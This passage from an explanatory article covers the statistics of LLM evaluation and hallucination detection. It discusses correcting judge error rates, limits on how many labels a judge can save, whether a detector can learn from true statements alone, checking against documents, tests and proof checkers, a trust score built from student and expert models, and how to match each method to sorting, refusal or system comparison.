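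or about 21%. To check this, take 1,000 outputs of which 214 are wrong. The detector flags 171 of the wrong ones and 79 of the 786 right ones, which makes 250.

The correction's accuracy depends on how well the sensitivity and specificity are estimated. If people labelled 50 right answers to estimate the specificity, its true value could easily lie between 82% and 98%. Even with the sensitivity known exactly, the estimated error rate could then be anywhere from 11% to 29%.

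The rates can also differ between kinds of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that includes a judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate and can let them vary between parts of a test set. According to the paper, most existing evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as true or apply rough corrections that ignore its uncertainty.

### How many labels can a judge save?

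If a judge labels thousands of outputs and people label a few hundred, researchers can use the human labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it from the judge's estimate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

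An example shows where the limit comes from. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the share of human labels still needed is

1 − (correlation between the verdicts and the truth)²

Suppose the evaluated model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so half of its flags are false. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the answers' actual correctness is 0.44, so a study that needed 1,000 human labels would still need about 560. If the judge and model remain equally accurate, the reduction in labels approaches half as both near perfect accuracy, but never exceeds it.

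A judge that is much better than the model can save far more labels. If the judge wrongly flagged only 20 right answers, the same study would need about 190 labels. The limit therefore matters most for evaluating the newest models, when no clearly better judge exists. It also applies to a model that judges itself, unless it is better at checking answers than at producing them. Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in their experiments than the limit allows.

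### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied whether a detector needs examples of false statements. Their mathematical setting has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector receives the true statements of the actual world one after another, and can look up whether a statement is true in any world on the list and whether the model can produce it. The detector succeeds if, from some point on, it is always right about whether the model produces anything false.

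They proved that this is possible only if the detector could also work out which world is the actual one. Earlier work had shown that to be impossible for most lists of worlds. For example, suppose the statements are numbered, and either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown number are. The model can produce every statement. After seeing statements 1 to 1,000, the detector can't tell whether number 1,001 is false or simply hasn't appeared yet. If it decides that the model makes no errors, only the first 1,000 statements may be true. If it decides that the model does make errors, number 1,001 may appear next.

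Detection is always possible if the detector has statements labelled as false. It checks whether the model can produce each one. If the model makes errors, the detector will eventually find one.

The setting is far from practice. The detector has unlimited time and computing power, its examples contain no mistakes, and there are no prompts. It also judges everything a model can say, whereas a self-check scores one answer. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make the negative result more convincing, since real detection should be harder. That seems fair if the goal is perfect detection, but an imperfect detector can still be useful. The positive result is also limited. It requires that every false statement eventually appear with a label, and it doesn't show that 50 or 500 labels are enough. Conformal methods avoid this problem by guaranteeing only an average error rate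 on similar questions.

### Checking against outside evidence

Outside evidence can catch an error that every model repeats. In the SelfCheckGPT experiment, checking against a Wikipedia paragraph worked better than checking against twenty samples. Similarly, a short program can settle whether 3,691 is prime by trying every possible divisor up to 60, since 61 times 61 is more than 3,691, whereas self-checking needed ten rewordings of the question and a second model.

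*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, distinguishes judges that work only from the context they receive from judges that reach a verdict through explicit checks. What such a check can establish depends on the kind of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | Claims that the document states or contradicts | Claims it doesn't mention, and whether the document itself is right |
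| Program tests | The program's behavior on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the tests match what the user wanted |
| Proof checker | That each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before | Whether the formal statement means the same as the original question |

A museum catalogue might confirm that the painter was born in Hull but not mention her teacher. A score for the whole biography should not then treat the claim about her teacher as confirmed. The catalogue could also describe another painter with the same name. Unless a person compares the claim with the catalogue, a model has to judge whether the catalogue supports it, and the model can still make mistakes.

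Program tests and proof checkers avoid that last problem because they follow fixed rules. A test for a date-sorting function, for example, passes only if the function returns the expected order. But if the model writes both the function and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both, such as treating 03/04 as 3 April when the user meant 4 March. A person who writes even a few of the tests adds information that the model doesn't have.

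### A statistical measure of trust

Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, propose a score for cases where no verified answer is available. It estimates whether a larger "expert" model would have written the same thing as the smaller "student" model whose answers need checking. The expert is needed only while building the score:

1. The expert and the student answer the same questions.
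2. A program marks each token in the student's answer as correct if the expert's answer has the same token in the same position.
3. For each common token, the program learns which of the student's internal states tend to go with a match, and uses them to estimate the probability of a match in new answers.
4. It combines these probabilities with the student's token probabilities and entropies into 15 measures of the whole answer.
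5. A classifier learns from labelled answers how the 15 measures relate to correctness.

The second step makes agreement depend heavily on wording. "She was born in Hull" and "The painter was born in Hull" have no word in the same position, so a student that gave the first answer would get no credit if the expert gave the second. The estimate may still indicate that the material is familiar to the student, but it isn't the probability that a claim is true.

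The method is meant to work without a reference, but training its classifier also requires answers labelled as correct or incorrect. For short programs in BF, a language with only eight commands, Ermilova and colleagues labelled answers by running them. For medicine and mathematics, other language models supplied the labels. When the same 6,845 mathematics answers were labelled in two ways, one marked 94% as correct and the other 50%. Classifiers trained on these two sets of labels would learn very different standards for which answers to trust.

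A simple classifier using all 15 measures had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 on the programs and between 0.66 and 0.84 on medical questions, depending on the student. Guessing would give 0.50. Part of the improvement over older measures may come from combining many measures, since the main comparison is with single ones. For the student with the best result, perplexity alone reached 0.82.

In mathematics, the balanced accuracy was 0.65 with one set of labels and 0.71 with the other. But when the researchers trained the classifier on one batch of problems and tested it on the next, the accuracy fell to 0.52 and 0.50, no better than guessing. They attribute this to differences between the batches. A user would face the same problem, because new questions rarely have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the old ones.

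Ermilova and colleagues say that in medicine the scores can help decide which answers to send for further checking, but are not clinical validation. That use is reasonable for someone with access to the student's internal states. Despite the paper's title, the evidence doesn't justify skipping the check when a score is high.

### Which remedy for which use?

Sorting texts for human review requires the least from a self-check score. An editor with 500 biographies and time to read 50 needs a score that ranks the worst ones near the top, but it doesn't have to be well calibrated. Rewordings and a second model can improve the ranking without any labels. The editor should also read a random sample of the texts that passed, to look for errors the score missed. If 100 texts sampled this way contain no errors, probably fewer than 3% of all the texts that passed are faulty.

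Automatic refusal needs labelled questions, since nobody looks at an answer before the user does. The questions should be a random sample of what users ask, and people have to label new ones whenever the model or the users change. Anyone setting the cutoff should also measure the error rate among the answers given, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. If one wrong answer could do serious harm, as with a drug dose, an acceptable average error rate isn't enough, and the system has to look the answer up.

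Comparing systems requires labels for each one, because a judge may be better at catching one system's errors than another's. Suppose a judge flags 25% of the outputs of each of two systems, with a specificity of 90% for both. If its sensitivity is 80% for the first system but only 60% for the second, because the second makes mistakes more like the judge's own, the corrected error rates are 21% and 30%. Kim and colleagues found a similar distortion when they used a judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend checking every combination of judge and model against known answers.

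Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't remove its bias. In one experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), choosing comparisons more efficiently raised the share of the best systems found from 0.50 to only 0.51 when the analysis ignored the judge's bias. Small differences between systems also take many human labels to establish. Telling an error rate of 21% from one of 24% takes about 1,500 labels per system if the systems answer different questions. A judge no more accurate than the systems could at best reduce that to about 750.
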